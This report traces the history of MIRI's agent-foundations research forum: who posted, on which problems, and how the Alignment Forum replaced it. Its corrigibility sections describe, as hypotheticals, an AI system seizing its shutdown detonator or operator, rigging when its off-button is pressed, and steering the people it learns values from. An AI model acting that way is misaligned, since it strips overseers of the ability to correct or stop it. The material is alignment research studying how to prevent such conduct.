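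EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the announcement of the successor site's beta to 10 July 2018. No count covers the 14 months before that, so it is unknown whether activity on the IAFF was declining or still high by then.

### MIRI's own measures of success

Soares became MIRI's executive director at the start of June 2015, and less than two weeks later he answered readers' questions in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*. One reader asked how MIRI measured its success. Soares joked about the number of friendly AIs produced, then listed several measures, starting with the number of posts on the forum. He also listed papers, conferences, research associates, workshop attendees, and the number of people not employed by MIRI who had produced a technical result.

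The measure of forum posts ignores who wrote them, so a month with 12 posts by one employee would score the same as a month with one post each by 12 outsiders. The measure of outside results is closer to a measure of participation, but it counts people instead of posts, and only people who produced a result. In the sample, 11 of the 14 authors were not known to be employees. Some of them posted results, while others posted questions, sketches or links.

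The second measure also became easier to satisfy soon after Soares described it, when MIRI began paying its research associates. The associates were still not employees, so their results would still have counted, but those results were weaker evidence of whether the programme attracted people on its merits.

In a MIRI review, Malo described Kosoy's research on "optimal estimators", a framework for reasoning about questions that are too hard to compute, as a large and separate body of work. Kosoy had not formally published it, but much of it was on the forum. This fits the count, in which Kosoy wrote more of the sample than anyone else, measured by reading time. The review also credited Benson-Tilsen, Armstrong and Eisenstat with work on the forum. Eisenstat's first counterexample to one of Garrabrant's conjectures is dated 17 July 2015 on GreaterWrong, two years before MIRI hired Eisenstat.

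The review of 2016 mentioned the forum mainly in passing. It pointed readers to an index of decision theory posts that Benson-Tilsen kept there, but gave no total comparable to the 139 posts for 2015. MIRI may have stopped treating the number of posts as a measure of success, or Bourgon may have just left the total out.

### What MIRI's selections leave out

MIRI's newsletters sometimes included a short list headed "New at IAFF". The December 2015 newsletter listed four posts. At least three were by people who were research associates when they wrote them: one by Armstrong, one by Benson-Tilsen, and one by Kosoy and Garrabrant together. Going by this list alone, associates look even more dominant than in the sample.

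But a list of four posts would typically have left out about two-thirds of a month's posts, since the forum averaged nearly 12 a month in 2015. Suppose that in one month staff wrote three posts, associates six and strangers three. An editor who wanted the four posts closest to MIRI's current papers might choose one by a staff member and three by associates. Anyone who took the newsletter as a record of the forum would then conclude that strangers had written nothing, when they had written a quarter of the posts. An editor who wanted to show that the forum attracted new people could list all three posts by strangers, which would make their share look larger than it was.

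The annual reviews have a similar bias, because they mention posts as examples of progress on MIRI's agenda. They were less likely to mention a competent post on a neighbouring problem, or one that showed an idea didn't work. Eisenstat's counterexamples are an exception, and they refuted a conjecture from one of MIRI's own workshops.

The lack of a list of forum posts in a newsletter isn't evidence that the month was quiet, either. MIRI's August 2016 newsletter had no "New at IAFF" section among its research updates, though it came out between two of the busiest periods in the sample (MIRI 2016). The newsletters are good evidence that particular people posted, but not of how posts were divided among them.

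### What a count of posts misses

Weighting posts by length changes the shares most. The 42 posts would take 177 minutes to read, by GreaterWrong's estimates. Kosoy's six account for 67 of those minutes, or 38 per cent, and Armstrong's twelve for 13 per cent. The staff share falls from 24 per cent of posts to 16 per cent of reading time, while the research associates' share rises from 57 to 76 per cent.

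Reading time also understates some contributions. A link to a long document elsewhere counts as a one-minute read, and newcomers could submit only links. A short post can also contain an important result. Garrabrant's six posts take seven minutes to read in total, but four of them date from the weeks after MIRI released his work on logical induction, a method for reasoning under logical uncertainty that MIRI considered possibly its most significant technical result to date. Three of those four posts gave further properties of reasoners that use this method.

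Scores are not much help in judging quality, because they reflect where and when people read a post as well as what they thought of it. One LessWrong essay has 106 points in one copy of GreaterWrong's listings and 115 in another, because readers can still vote on old posts. A clearer example is one of Armstrong's double postings, "Counterfactual do-what-I-mean". He published the two copies a minute apart, but GreaterWrong gives one 5 points and the other none.

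A count of posts also leaves out comments, which were spread very unevenly. More than half of the 42 posts have no comments, while Taylor's "A sketch of a value-learning sovereign" has 15. Armstrong's "Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning" (2017) drew ten comments, five by Armstrong himself, four by Taylor, and one by IAFF-User-256. IAFF-User-256's comment corrected several calculations, including an expected utility that should have been 0.275 instead of 0.525. A count of posts records this whole exchange as one post by Armstrong and leaves out IAFF-User-256.

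Joint work causes a similar problem, because the archive's listings give one name per post. MIRI credited "Superrationality in Arbitrary Games" to both Kosoy and Garrabrant, but the archive can list only one of them. Some people also worked mainly through other channels. Critch joined MIRI in September 2015 and proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, but he published it as a paper, so he is missing from the sample although he contributed to the same research programme. Conversely, a digest of other people's posts, such as those from the launch week, counts as a post by its compiler.

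Finally, the archive may be incomplete, because authors or moderators may have removed posts and the 2018 import may have missed some. As a rough check, someone with the addresses of all imported posts could correct the known date errors, count the posts from 2015, and compare the total with MIRI's figure of 139. A total well below 139 would mean that posts had gone missing. A total of 139 or more would be less conclusive, because MIRI may have left posts by strangers out of its figure, and those posts could make up for missing ones.

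## 2014 to 2018: the problems that drew authors from outside MIRI

Outside authors took up some of MIRI's problems far more than others. The pattern already appears in the three digests from the launch week, which list the forum's posts on updateless decision theory (UDT), reflective oracles and corrigibility. The table, compiled for this report, counts the posts in those lists from the forum's opening in November 2014 to about 21 March 2015. It leaves out papers and posts that only explained background.

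| Subject of the digest | Research posts | By Fallenstein or Soares | By others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless decision theory | 14 | 10 | Slepnev, Benson-Tilsen, LaVictoire and Taylor, 1 each |
| Reflective oracles | 7 | 5 | Stiennon and Taylor, 1 each |
| Corrigibility and related ideas | 15 | 3 | Armstrong, 12 |

Two digests list the same post by Taylor, so it appears in two rows. Fallenstein and Soares worked at MIRI throughout those months. LaVictoire joined the staff only in March 2015, so his post may also have come from outside MIRI. Nisan Stiennon, whose position at the time is unknown, wrote up an idea of Christiano's.

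Corrigibility drew the most posts from outside MIRI, but only because Armstrong wrote so many of them. Decision theory drew fewer outside posts, but from more people. Logical uncertainty had no digest, and most of the outside work on it came later in 2015.

### Decision theory

Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it) was probably the first outsider to post a technical model. He had some contact with MIRI's researchers, since Fallenstein mentioned in a reply to the post having shown him a definition during a visit. Slepnev described the post as a simplified introduction to ideas that he, Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov had already developed. LaVictoire believed it was the first construction of a UDT algorithm in provability logic, which deals with statements about what a mathematical theory can prove.

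In Slepnev's model, both the agent's action and its result are sentences of arithmetic. Let A stand for "the agent acts" and O for "the good outcome happens", and write □P for "arithmetic proves P". The agent follows the rule

A ↔ □(A → O)

The agent acts exactly when arithmetic proves that acting implies the good outcome. Suppose first that the outcome O happens exactly when the agent takes action A, so that O is the same as A. "If A then A" has a trivial proof, so the agent acts and gets the outcome.

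Suppose the agent gets the outcome only by holding back, so that O is "not A". The sentence "if A then not A" is equivalent to "not A", so the agent will act only if arithmetic proves that it won't. Such a proof would make the agent act, which would make the proved statement false, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is sound. The agent therefore holds back and again gets the outcome. No physical cause links the action to the outcome in this model, and Slepnev called the connection "logical causality".

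When several actions are possible, the agent looks for every provable statement of the form "if I do this, that will happen" and picks the action with the best result. The danger is that if the agent can prove it won't take some action, it can also prove that taking it would lead to any result, because a false statement implies anything. Slepnev first wrote that his approach made such spurious statements unprovable.

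Fallenstein found an exception. Suppose one action yields 5 and another yields 10. The agent may be able to prove that it will take the better action, and hence that the worse one would also yield 10. This spurious statement does no harm, because the agent gets 10 anyway. Slepnev accepted the correction, and LaVictoire said that only the harmful spurious statements needed eliminating.

Abram Demski, then a research associate, asked how the agent could handle logical uncertainty and suggested that it look for provable lower bounds on expected value. He liked that nobody has to tell the agent where it is in the world, since it automatically treats any provably equivalent program as a copy of itself. He was less happy with the name "logical causality", because the method covers only suppositions about the agent's actions, not ones like "what if π = 3?"

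MIRI's staff built a good deal on this framework. Fallenstein proved results about when UDT succeeds and wrote a program that computes what a UDT agent will do. LaVictoire found that the main success result does not extend to problems whose outcome depends on whether the agent *provably* takes some action.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, also from outside MIRI, studied a version that "plays chicken with the universe". Before weighing consequences, the agent tries to prove, for each action, that it won't take that action. If it finds a proof, it takes the action immediately. A sound theory therefore can't prove in advance that the agent will avoid an action, which removes one source of spurious statements. Fallenstein later showed that a related agent could still go wrong when it analysed other programs.

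Vanessa Kosoy's first link to the forum, in March 2015, was also about UDT. In December 2015, Demski posted about logical counterfactuals that stay consistent when an agent modifies itself, and in October 2016, Benson-Tilsen posted a list of requirements for a decision theory. Neither had yet joined MIRI's staff. Different outsiders kept writing about decision theory for about two years, though MIRI's employees did most of the early work.

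### Reflective oracles

Slepnev's agents reason by proof, but much of economics assumes a player who knows what every available action would lead to. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explained why this assumption fails when the world contains other players of the same kind. If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither finishes. Unlimited computing power does not help, because even a device that predicts all ordinary programs cannot in general predict programs that use the device.

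A reflective oracle avoids the problem by answering some questions at random. A program gives the oracle another program M and a threshold p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

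The same reasoning solves matching pennies. Players A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins a dollar if the choices match, and B wins it if they differ. Let p be the probability that A plays heads and q the probability that B does. Heads earns A an average of q dollars and tails earns 1 − q, so A prefers heads when q is above ½. B prefers heads when p is below ½. Each player asks the oracle which choice is better and follows the answer.

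1. If q is above ½, the oracle tells A to play heads, so p = 1. B then plays tails, which makes q = 0 and contradicts the starting assumption.
2. If q is below ½, A plays tails, so p = 0. B then plays heads, which makes q = 1, another contradiction.
3. So q must be ½. B chooses at random only when heads and tails are equally good for B, which requires p = ½ as well.

Both players therefore choose heads half the time. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues proved more generally that when players consult an oracle in this way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly. They also proved that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the players to it.

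They also showed how to turn a finite set of questions into a game. For n questions about programs that each consult the oracle at most B times, the game needs n(2B + 1) players. The self-contradicting program above becomes a three-player game.

### From a comment to a joint paper

The version with programs and thresholds grew out of Christiano's comment on the forum's first technical post. Fallenstein had stated the idea in set theory, with sentences in place of programs, and assumed the existence of a "strongly inaccessible cardinal", an infinite number so large that the usual axioms cannot prove it exists. Readers needed to know a fair amount of advanced logic to check the proof.

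Christiano suggested an oracle that takes a program and returns a close estimate of the probability that the program outputs 1. He had discussed the idea with Aaronson in March 2013 and worked on it with Taylor after a MIRI workshop that April, but he had forgotten about it until Fallenstein's post led him to look back at his emails. In the same discussion, Daniel Dewey wanted a version that computer scientists without much mathematical background could follow.

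Fallenstein simplified Christiano's proposal by replacing the estimate with a yes-or-no question about a threshold. The first version gave useful answers only about programs that were certain to halt however the oracle behaved. After another exchange with Christiano, Fallenstein dropped this requirement in *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015). The new oracle treats a stalled program as though it had kept producing output and fills in the missing probabilities arbitrarily.

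The change mattered for Solomonoff induction, which predicts by considering all possible programs and giving more weight to short ones. Some of those programs stall, and no oracle can reliably identify them if the programs can query it too, because a program could query whether it will stall and then do the opposite. With the new oracle, one can run a randomly chosen program and query the oracle about the result without first checking whether the program stalls. Fallenstein thanked Matt Elder for help with the details and credited "Marcello" (presumably Marcello Herreshoff, whom MIRI hired two years later) with proving that a simpler oracle was just as powerful.

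Taylor argued in a comment that the oracles corresponded to Nash equilibria, and later posted a draft paper on the forum for criticism. The draft became the joint paper, which lists Christiano at UC Berkeley. Fallenstein and colleagues also published a five-page version at a 2015 conference on logic and rationality. The longer paper lists Taylor at MIRI, which makes MIRI's part in the result look larger than it was, because she did much of the work before starting there that August.

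### What others did with the oracles

Slepnev immediately asked about two weaknesses. Many games have several Nash equilibria, and he asked what decides which one the players reach. Fallenstein agreed that the choice was "outsourced to the oracle". Slepnev also asked what would happen in a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents. Fallenstein replied that both would defect, but added that this was not a recommendation. The oracles explained ordinary game theory but did not fix the problem that had drawn many of the forum's authors to decision theory.

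Taylor tried to combine the oracles with UDT, but her *Forum Digest* called the result unsatisfactory because an agent would consider its influence only on exact copies of itself. Stiennon's post described Christiano's idea for using the oracles. In a thought experiment, a person works on a philosophical question by asking copies of themselves further questions. The copies can do the same, and the oracle supplies the answers immediately.

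Jan Leike, who was not on MIRI's staff, led the most substantial follow-up. Economists had known since 1993 that it is hard to define an interestingly broad set of strategies that also contains each player's best response. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, reported that reflective oracles solved this "grain of truth" problem. Leike's work also showed that players who always take the best action given their beliefs may not reach a Nash equilibrium, but that players who use Thompson sampling do converge to one. In Thompson sampling, a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true. Leike's paper with Taylor and Fallenstein appeared at a leading AI conference in 2016.

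Kosoy tried a different approach to the same problem in October 2016, in a post that has no comments in the archive. A later post, *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles*, tried to build oracles that would lead players to a chosen solution. The construction worked only under an assumption about continuous strategies that its author considered unrealistic.

Work on the subject has continued. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) proved that agents using Thompson sampling converge to approximate Nash equilibria in unknown, computable multiplayer environments, and that computers can approximate the solution as closely as desired. About nine years after Fallenstein's 2015 existence proof appeared, Cole Wyeth corrected a technical point in it.

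### Utility indifference

For years before the forum existed, Armstrong had been working on how to switch off an uncooperative AI system. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turned against people. A capable system would take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to make the system indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

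His method adds a compensating term to the system's utility function, which scores possible outcomes. Let u be the original score, U<sub>off</sub> the expected score if the system is shut down and U<sub>on</sub> the expected score if it keeps running. When a shutdown happens, the system receives

v = u − U<sub>off</sub> + U<sub>on</sub>

and otherwise it receives u as before. If running on is worth 10 on average and shutting down is worth 4, the bonus for shutting down is 10 − 4 = 6.

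With an even chance of shutdown and no bonus, the system expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so it would give up almost 3 points to disable the switch. With the bonus, it expects 10 whatever the chance of shutdown, so it has nothing to gain by interfering. A bonus of 7 would make shutting down worth 11, and the system would try to cause a shutdown.

The method is attractive because designers can calculate the bonus from the system's own utility function without understanding what the system values. Armstrong preferred to tie the shutdown to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the system could not change. He also warned that a system that rewrote its own code might keep the bonus but undermine its purpose, for example by valuing defection more highly in situations the bonus did not cover.

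### The flaw

The trouble comes from the same algebra that makes the method work. If the probability of shutdown is p, the system's expected score is

(1 − p)U<sub>on</sub> + p(U<sub>off</sub> − U<sub>off</sub> + U<sub>on</sub>) = U<sub>on</sub>

The system no longer takes the real value of being shut down into account. Until a shutdown happens, it plans as though one could never happen, so it will not spend even a little effort on leaving its work in a safe state, even if a shutdown is almost certain.

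The problem gets worse if the system can influence when people press the button. Suppose it buys a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning a prize worth 1,000 points, and arranges for someone to press the button unless the ticket wins. If nobody presses the button, the ticket must have won, so U<sub>on</sub> is about 1,010. The bonus raises the shutdown case to the same figure. The system therefore values the plan at about 1,010 points, even though the ticket will almost certainly lose and the system will be shut down.

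Fallenstein analysed this kind of behaviour in a post on "infinite improbability drives". The post concerned a version of indifference from a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong. According to Fallenstein's *Forum Digest*, Armstrong's original method avoided the exact problem described in that paper, but it too in effect gave the system distorted probabilities, which could still make it act foolishly.

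Armstrong proposed using a chaotic random event that the system could not influence. For example, a machine that makes predictions could have a small chance of saying nothing and otherwise predict what would happen if it said nothing. It would then have no reason to choose a prediction for its effect on people. In November 2014, Fallenstein had proposed a different way to remove the same incentive, so staff and outsiders were working on this question in parallel.

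Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* described a problem with relying on rare events. The system ignores nearly all the situations it will face, and its beliefs about the button and the people around it become strange. It may plan for a world in which people try to press the button, the button fails to go down, and they use bombs instead. Taylor thought that telling people not to use bombs in that case would be a brittle and unrealistic fix, and she was unsure whether any version of indifference could avoid the problem. MIRI counted her post as part of its 2016 work on error tolerance, where it rated its progress that year as limited.

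### Armstrong on value learning

Armstrong also ran into problems when he applied indifference to value learning. In *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), he pointed out that learning values differs from learning facts, because an agent's existing values may give it a reason to interfere with learning new ones. He found a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but thought this might be too restrictive.

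Suppose an AI system is unsure whether people want bridges or gardens, and will ask them. It can score 10 points if the answer is bridges but only 4 if the answer is gardens. The system has a reason to ask, but also a reason to steer people towards bridges. A bonus of 6 for gardens removes the reason to steer. But the system then scores 10 after either answer, so it has no reason to prevent someone from corrupting the answer or flipping a coin instead.

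*Learning values versus indifference*, a post from a series on AI control, stated the dilemma in general terms. An indifferent agent accepts a change of values but doesn't care whether it learns the right ones, while an uncertain agent wants to learn but has an incentive to manipulate what it learns. On the forum, Armstrong and Taylor were still discussing combinations of indifference and learning in 2017.

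By March 2015 Armstrong had also proposed an agent that does well on one goal while having little effect on others, a way to block deals between agents that never meet, and several ways to make a system act as if an unlikely event were going to happen. In reply to Fallenstein's digest, he said that some of these ideas would probably be superseded. He also objected that one of them, a "resource gathering agent", did not belong under low-impact agents, and Fallenstein moved it.

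Other outsiders seldom joined in. Kaj Sotala's link about a corrigible system has only four comments. But Armstrong found a collaborator outside MIRI, Laurent Orseau of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and they published *Safely Interruptible Agents* in 2016.

### Logical uncertainty

Kosoy came to logical uncertainty from a career outside academia. AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, introduced Kosoy as having more than 15 years of experience in software engineering. On the forum, Kosoy developed a theory of optimal estimators, which defines the best guess an efficient program can make.

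Nobody knows a fast way to tell, for every very large number, whether its smallest prime factor ends in 3, but a quick program can do better than a blind guess. It can try dividing by small primes, and the first one that divides the number evenly settles the question. If none does, the program might assign a probability of about 25 per cent, since large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often.

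Kosoy first called the best such program an "optimal predictor", and later an "optimal polynomial-time estimator". Write f(x) for the true answer to question x, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and P(x) for the program's guess. P is optimal if, for every rival program Q that also runs efficiently,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

Here E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) shrinks towards zero as k grows. A rival may do slightly better on questions of any given size, but its advantage must vanish as the questions get larger.

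This condition makes the guesses behave much like ordinary probabilities. Suppose P assigns a 70 per cent probability to yes on a quarter of the questions, an efficient program can identify that group, and the right answer to half the questions in it is yes. P's average squared error on the group is 0.29. A predictor that assigns 50 per cent there and copies P everywhere else has an error of 0.25 on the group, which lowers the overall average error by 0.01. If that advantage lasts as the questions get larger, P was not optimal.

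The estimates of optimal predictors also add up roughly as probabilities should. Suppose one optimal predictor estimates the chance that a computation outputs 3, and another the chance that it outputs 7. Neither predictor's errors contain a substantial pattern that an efficient program could exploit, because the program could then use that pattern to improve the predictions. The same is true of the two errors added together, so the sum of the predictions is an optimal prediction of "3 or 7". The sum can hardly exceed 1 by much, because another predictor could then do better by replacing every larger figure with 1. MIRI had asked for this kind of consistency in its research agenda.

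According to MIRI, Kosoy's theory was closer than logical induction, MIRI's main approach, to the study of how hard problems are to compute. There is little sign that other forum authors built on Kosoy's work. No post title by anyone else in the first half of December 2015 or the second half of October 2016 mentions optimal predictors, though a title is only weak evidence of what a post is about.

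### Garrabrant and Demski before and after

While still a student, Scott Garrabrant worked on the "Benford test", which concerns the first digits of a sequence of enormous numbers. In many fast-growing sequences, about 30.1 per cent of the numbers begin with 1. If a number is too large for a reasoner to work out its first digit, and there is no other useful pattern, the reasoner should give a probability of about 30.1 per cent that the digit is 1. A method that passes the test learns to do this from the earlier numbers in the sequence.

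Around the time MIRI hired him, Garrabrant posted an open problem and a variation on this test. In late 2015, he split logical uncertainty into two smaller problems. In 2016, as a MIRI employee, he found one method that solved both.

That method, logical induction, treats beliefs as prices. A contract pays one dollar if a mathematical statement is true, and its price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Each trader looks for mistakes in the prices using a strategy that an efficient program can carry out. The reasoner sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For instance, if the reasoner kept pricing contracts on the Benford sequence at 50 cents, a trader could make money by repeatedly selling them.

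Kosoy and Garrabrant both judge a reasoner by whether an efficient rival can beat it. Kosoy compares their average accuracy over a given distribution of questions, while in Garrabrant's theory the rivals are traders who try to profit as the reasoner's beliefs change over time. Garrabrant kept working on the same subject after joining MIRI.

Others quickly used his result. MIRI applied it to decision theory and to an agent's trust in its own future beliefs. In October 2016 Benson-Tilsen, still a research associate, posted about training "Garrabrant inductors" to predict counterfactuals. The idea had started outside MIRI, staff had developed it into a result, and outsiders were now building on that result.

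Demski had also worked on logical uncertainty before the forum existed. The "Demski prior" builds a mathematical theory by choosing statements at random, with short ones more likely, and skipping any that contradict those already chosen. The probability of a statement is the chance that it ends up in the theory. In December 2015 Demski posted a result about a modified version of the prior. Before the staff job, Demski posted about both logical uncertainty and decision theory.

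Several less established authors wrote on related subjects that month. Ronny Fernandez posted on a computable prior, and IAFF-User-4 posted on probabilities for statements about arithmetic. Sam Eisenstat had sent in counterexamples that summer. Logical uncertainty briefly attracted a wider group of outsiders in 2015 than any other problem on the agenda.

### Problems with few outside authors

Vingean reflection attracted little outside work for a problem so central to MIRI's plans. Christiano wrote about stable self-improvement as a research problem in November 2014, and Benson-Tilsen posted in December 2015 on probability distributions that trust their own expectations. MIRI's staff were short of ideas too. According to MIRI, the last big step before 2016 was Fallenstein's proposal in late 2012, and the institute had planned to give the problem less attention until it had better tools, one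 of which unexpectedly turned out to be logical induction.

Outsiders contributed to naturalized induction mostly through the oracles. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used them to define a version of Solomonoff induction for a world that contains the predictor, as well as a version of AIXI that can reason about copies of itself. Taylor's digest described this as progress on the problem but not a full solution. Apart from Taylor and Christiano, few outsiders seem to have worked on the problem directly.

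Only a few outside authors wrote about value learning, but they were well known. Armstrong and Christiano both wrote about it at length, and Christiano also published elsewhere. After MIRI began its machine learning agenda in 2016, its employees Taylor and Ryan Carey wrote about how a running system might learn from people. The forum's scope rules probably kept away some outside work on practical methods of learning values.

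### Why some problems drew outsiders

Prior interest best explains who started work on a problem. Armstrong's indifference paper is four years older than the forum. Christiano discussed his oracles with Aaronson 20 months before describing them on the forum, and Slepnev's post summarised ideas that several people had worked out earlier. *Welcome, new contributors!* mentioned many early users from the email list and LessWrong, who fit the same pattern.

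However, MIRI's staff still wrote most of the early posts on decision theory, even though many people on LessWrong had been interested in it for years. Proving theorems about Newcomb's problem was evidently much harder than forming opinions about it. Prior interest also doesn't explain Kosoy's work on optimal predictors very well, since Kosoy first posted about UDT and developed optimal predictors on the forum.

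MIRI's money and workshops helped some of this work. Christiano and Taylor developed their version of the oracles after a MIRI workshop, and MIRI supported the resulting paper. Garrabrant was a MIRI summer fellow. MIRI's payments to research associates probably gave Kosoy, Demski, Benson-Tilsen and Armstrong more time for long posts. But at least three of the four had posted on the forum before the payments began, and Armstrong had already written a dozen posts.

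The year 2016 provides a better test, because MIRI planned to focus more on error tolerance and value specification. It held three workshops on its machine learning agenda, which concentrated on those two areas. MIRI still made less progress on them than it had hoped, while work on logical uncertainty, where Garrabrant and Kosoy had been active since 2015, went very well.

MIRI also won a $75,000 grant for a corrigibility project with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, but the project was cancelled because MIRI could not fill the postdoctoral position in time. One failed search with a short deadline is weak evidence, but it suggests that suitable people were scarce as well as money. Russell later received a much larger grant to start a research centre that would study corrigibility among other problems.

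Whether a problem was easy to state on its own seems to have mattered more for later contributors than for the people who started the work. The oracles are the clearest example. Fallenstein's original version required advanced set theory. Christiano and Fallenstein then restated it in terms of programs and probabilities, so a computer scientist could use it without knowing anything about MIRI's agenda, and Leike and others did.

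Garrabrant's "Concise Open Problem in Logical Uncertainty" also suggests this. It has eight comments in the archive, more than any other forum post from the first half of December 2015, most of which have two or fewer. But Garrabrant was already well known on the forum, and people may find it easier to comment on a question than on a finished proof.

Optimal predictors are a counterexample, because they attracted few collaborators on the forum even though Kosoy's definition fits on one line and doesn't depend on MIRI's philosophy. One reason may be that the proofs were long and used complexity theory, while most of the forum's authors had come from logic or decision theory. Another may be that logical induction appeared in September 2016 and offered the same readers a different answer to many of the same questions.

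## July to October 2018: the Alignment Forum replaces the IAFF

By mid-2018, many of the forum's authors were publishing on LessWrong instead. Vanessa Kosoy raised this as a problem in *Meta IAFF vs LessWrong*, which GreaterWrong dates to 30 June 2018, ten days before the Alignment Forum opened. Kosoy had hoped the IAFF would eventually attract the whole alignment research community, not just the "MIRI-sphere", and thought the move to LessWrong was a step in the opposite direction.

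Kosoy also complained that LessWrong had no way to show only posts about alignment, so a researcher who wanted to catch up had to search through many unrelated posts. Kosoy asked for a filter, or at least for authors to keep posting links on the IAFF.

One author replied that they had never posted on the IAFF because they thought it was for "pages of equations", and promised to start adding links. Another preferred to have everyone on LessWrong, where people from different backgrounds could mix. Rohin Shah offered his weekly newsletter on alignment research as a partial solution, since it linked to nearly all the relevant posts on both sites, though sometimes two weeks late.

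GreaterWrong's listing for 27 June to 7 July 2018 supports Kosoy's account. By this report's count, only four posts in it are clearly from the IAFF: Kosoy's own and three links to posts on LessWrong. Alex Mennen posted one of the links, and IAFF-User-309, probably the author who had promised to add them, posted the other two a minute apart. In the same ten days, Abram Demski, Stuart Armstrong and Vladimir Slepnev, all early IAFF authors, published posts whose scores suggest they wrote them for LessWrong. The count may miss posts that authors put on both sites.

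### Why the developers replaced the site

The LessWrong and IAFF teams had already been discussing a new site for several months. The developers said they were replacing the IAFF because parts of its design made it difficult to maintain and made it harder to bring in new researchers. They also said the site was tied to agent foundations, and they wanted people with different approaches to alignment to talk to each other.

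They did not name the features that caused trouble, but the first two reasons fit what had happened in 2015. The organisers had lacked developer time from the start, and newcomers had to gain access through links and likes. The third reason reflected a change in the field. *Welcome, new contributors!* had based the IAFF's scope on MIRI's research mission, but by 2018 OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams with their own blogs. The developers thought no existing site was set up for discussion among the 50 to 100 people they believed were working on alignment.

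On 10 July 2018, *Announcing AlignmentForum.org beta* (Arnold, 2018) introduced a "semi-private" forum that ran on LessWrong's software. The developers valued LessWrong because newcomers could follow technical discussions there and join in, but they thought researchers also needed a more private space. To get the forum started, the developers copied over some suitable LessWrong posts and invited a few people to write new ones.

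The beta was closed at first, then open. According to the EA Forum, the site officially launched on 29 October 2018, when it took the name AI Alignment Forum. Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's lead developer, announced the launch on MIRI's blog in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*. He mentioned two months of open beta, so the closed stage probably lasted until about the end of August. He also wrote that MIRI had maintained the IAFF for "the past two years", but it was closer to four.

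Habryka said one of the main goals was to make it easier for new people to start doing alignment research. The plan included publishing three introductory series, at about one post a day. Scott Garrabrant and Demski of MIRI wrote *Embedded Agency*, and Shah compiled *Value Learning* at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley. The third was Paul Christiano's *Iterated Amplification*. Only one of the three series came from MIRI, which reflected the wider scope.

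In a comment on the site's later guide, *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), a reader who became interested in alignment in late 2021 recalled starting with the *Embedded Agency* series because it was at the top of the list. The reader found the illustrated version a confusing introduction but came to appreciate the series later.

### How the new system worked

Administrators invited researchers to become members of the Alignment Forum, and only members could post or comment there directly. Everything they published there also appeared automatically on LessWrong, marked with its origin. Anyone with a LessWrong account could comment on the LessWrong copy, but those comments appeared on the Alignment Forum only if someone promoted them.

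In July, only administrators could promote a comment. By the launch, any Alignment Forum member could promote a comment or a whole post. The author kept control of the promoted work and could reply directly to members' comments on it. The author also gained the right to vote on the Alignment Forum, but not full membership.

The two sites kept separate karma scores. LessWrong displayed a main score that combined votes from both sites, with the Alignment Forum score in smaller type beside it. The Alignment Forum displayed only its own score, which the developers hoped would be a better guide to what technical researchers thought.

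Suppose the doctoral student in logic from the earlier example arrives in November 2018 and notices a gap in a proof that a member posted. She comments under the LessWrong copy of the post. Everyone on LessWrong can read her comment immediately, but people who read only the Alignment Forum cannot. Three LessWrong users vote for it. A member then promotes it to the Alignment Forum, and two other members vote for it.

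If each vote is worth one point, and her own vote is ignored, LessWrong now shows a score of 5 with a 2 beside it, while the Alignment Forum shows only the 2. She can answer members who reply to her comment and can vote on other people's work, but she still cannot start a post on the Alignment Forum. If members often promote what she writes and give it a lot of karma, the system automatically recommends her to the moderators, who decide whether to invite her.

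On the IAFF, her comment would have stayed hidden from the public until two members liked it. Under the new system, she could talk publicly straight away, and her comment needed only one member's approval to reach the Alignment Forum.

| | IAFF, from March 2015 | Alignment Forum, from October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Anyone | Anyone |
| Comment | Members directly; other people's comments needed two likes to become public | Members directly; other people commented on LessWrong, and a member could promote the comment |
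| Post | Members directly; other people could submit links, which needed two likes to become public | Members directly; other people posted on LessWrong, and a member could promote the post |
| Vote | Members | Members, and anyone whose post or comment a member or administrator had promoted |
| Become a member | By invitation, after linking to some good original work | By invitation; the system recommended authors with frequent promotions and enough karma |

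A newcomer's chances still depended on whether members read the comments on LessWrong. During the beta, one reader asked whether replies there would reach an author's inbox or researchers would mostly ignore them. A developer said the team was still deciding on an approach, which would depend on the number and quality of comments. According to another reply, authors on the new forum had asked for an easier way to find the LessWrong comments, which suggests that at least some wanted to read them.

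At the launch, one member reported that comments written on GreaterWrong did not automatically appear on the Alignment Forum, so the member had to find each one on LessWrong and move it by hand.

### A small membership

The Alignment Forum had about 50 to 100 members at its launch, and the developers expected the number to grow "rarely and slowly". This was more than the 21 or so names known to have posted on the IAFF, though some members may never have posted. The developers also estimated that 50 to 100 people worked in the field. If both figures were right, most alignment researchers could have been members already, and the restrictions would mainly have affected people trying to enter the field.

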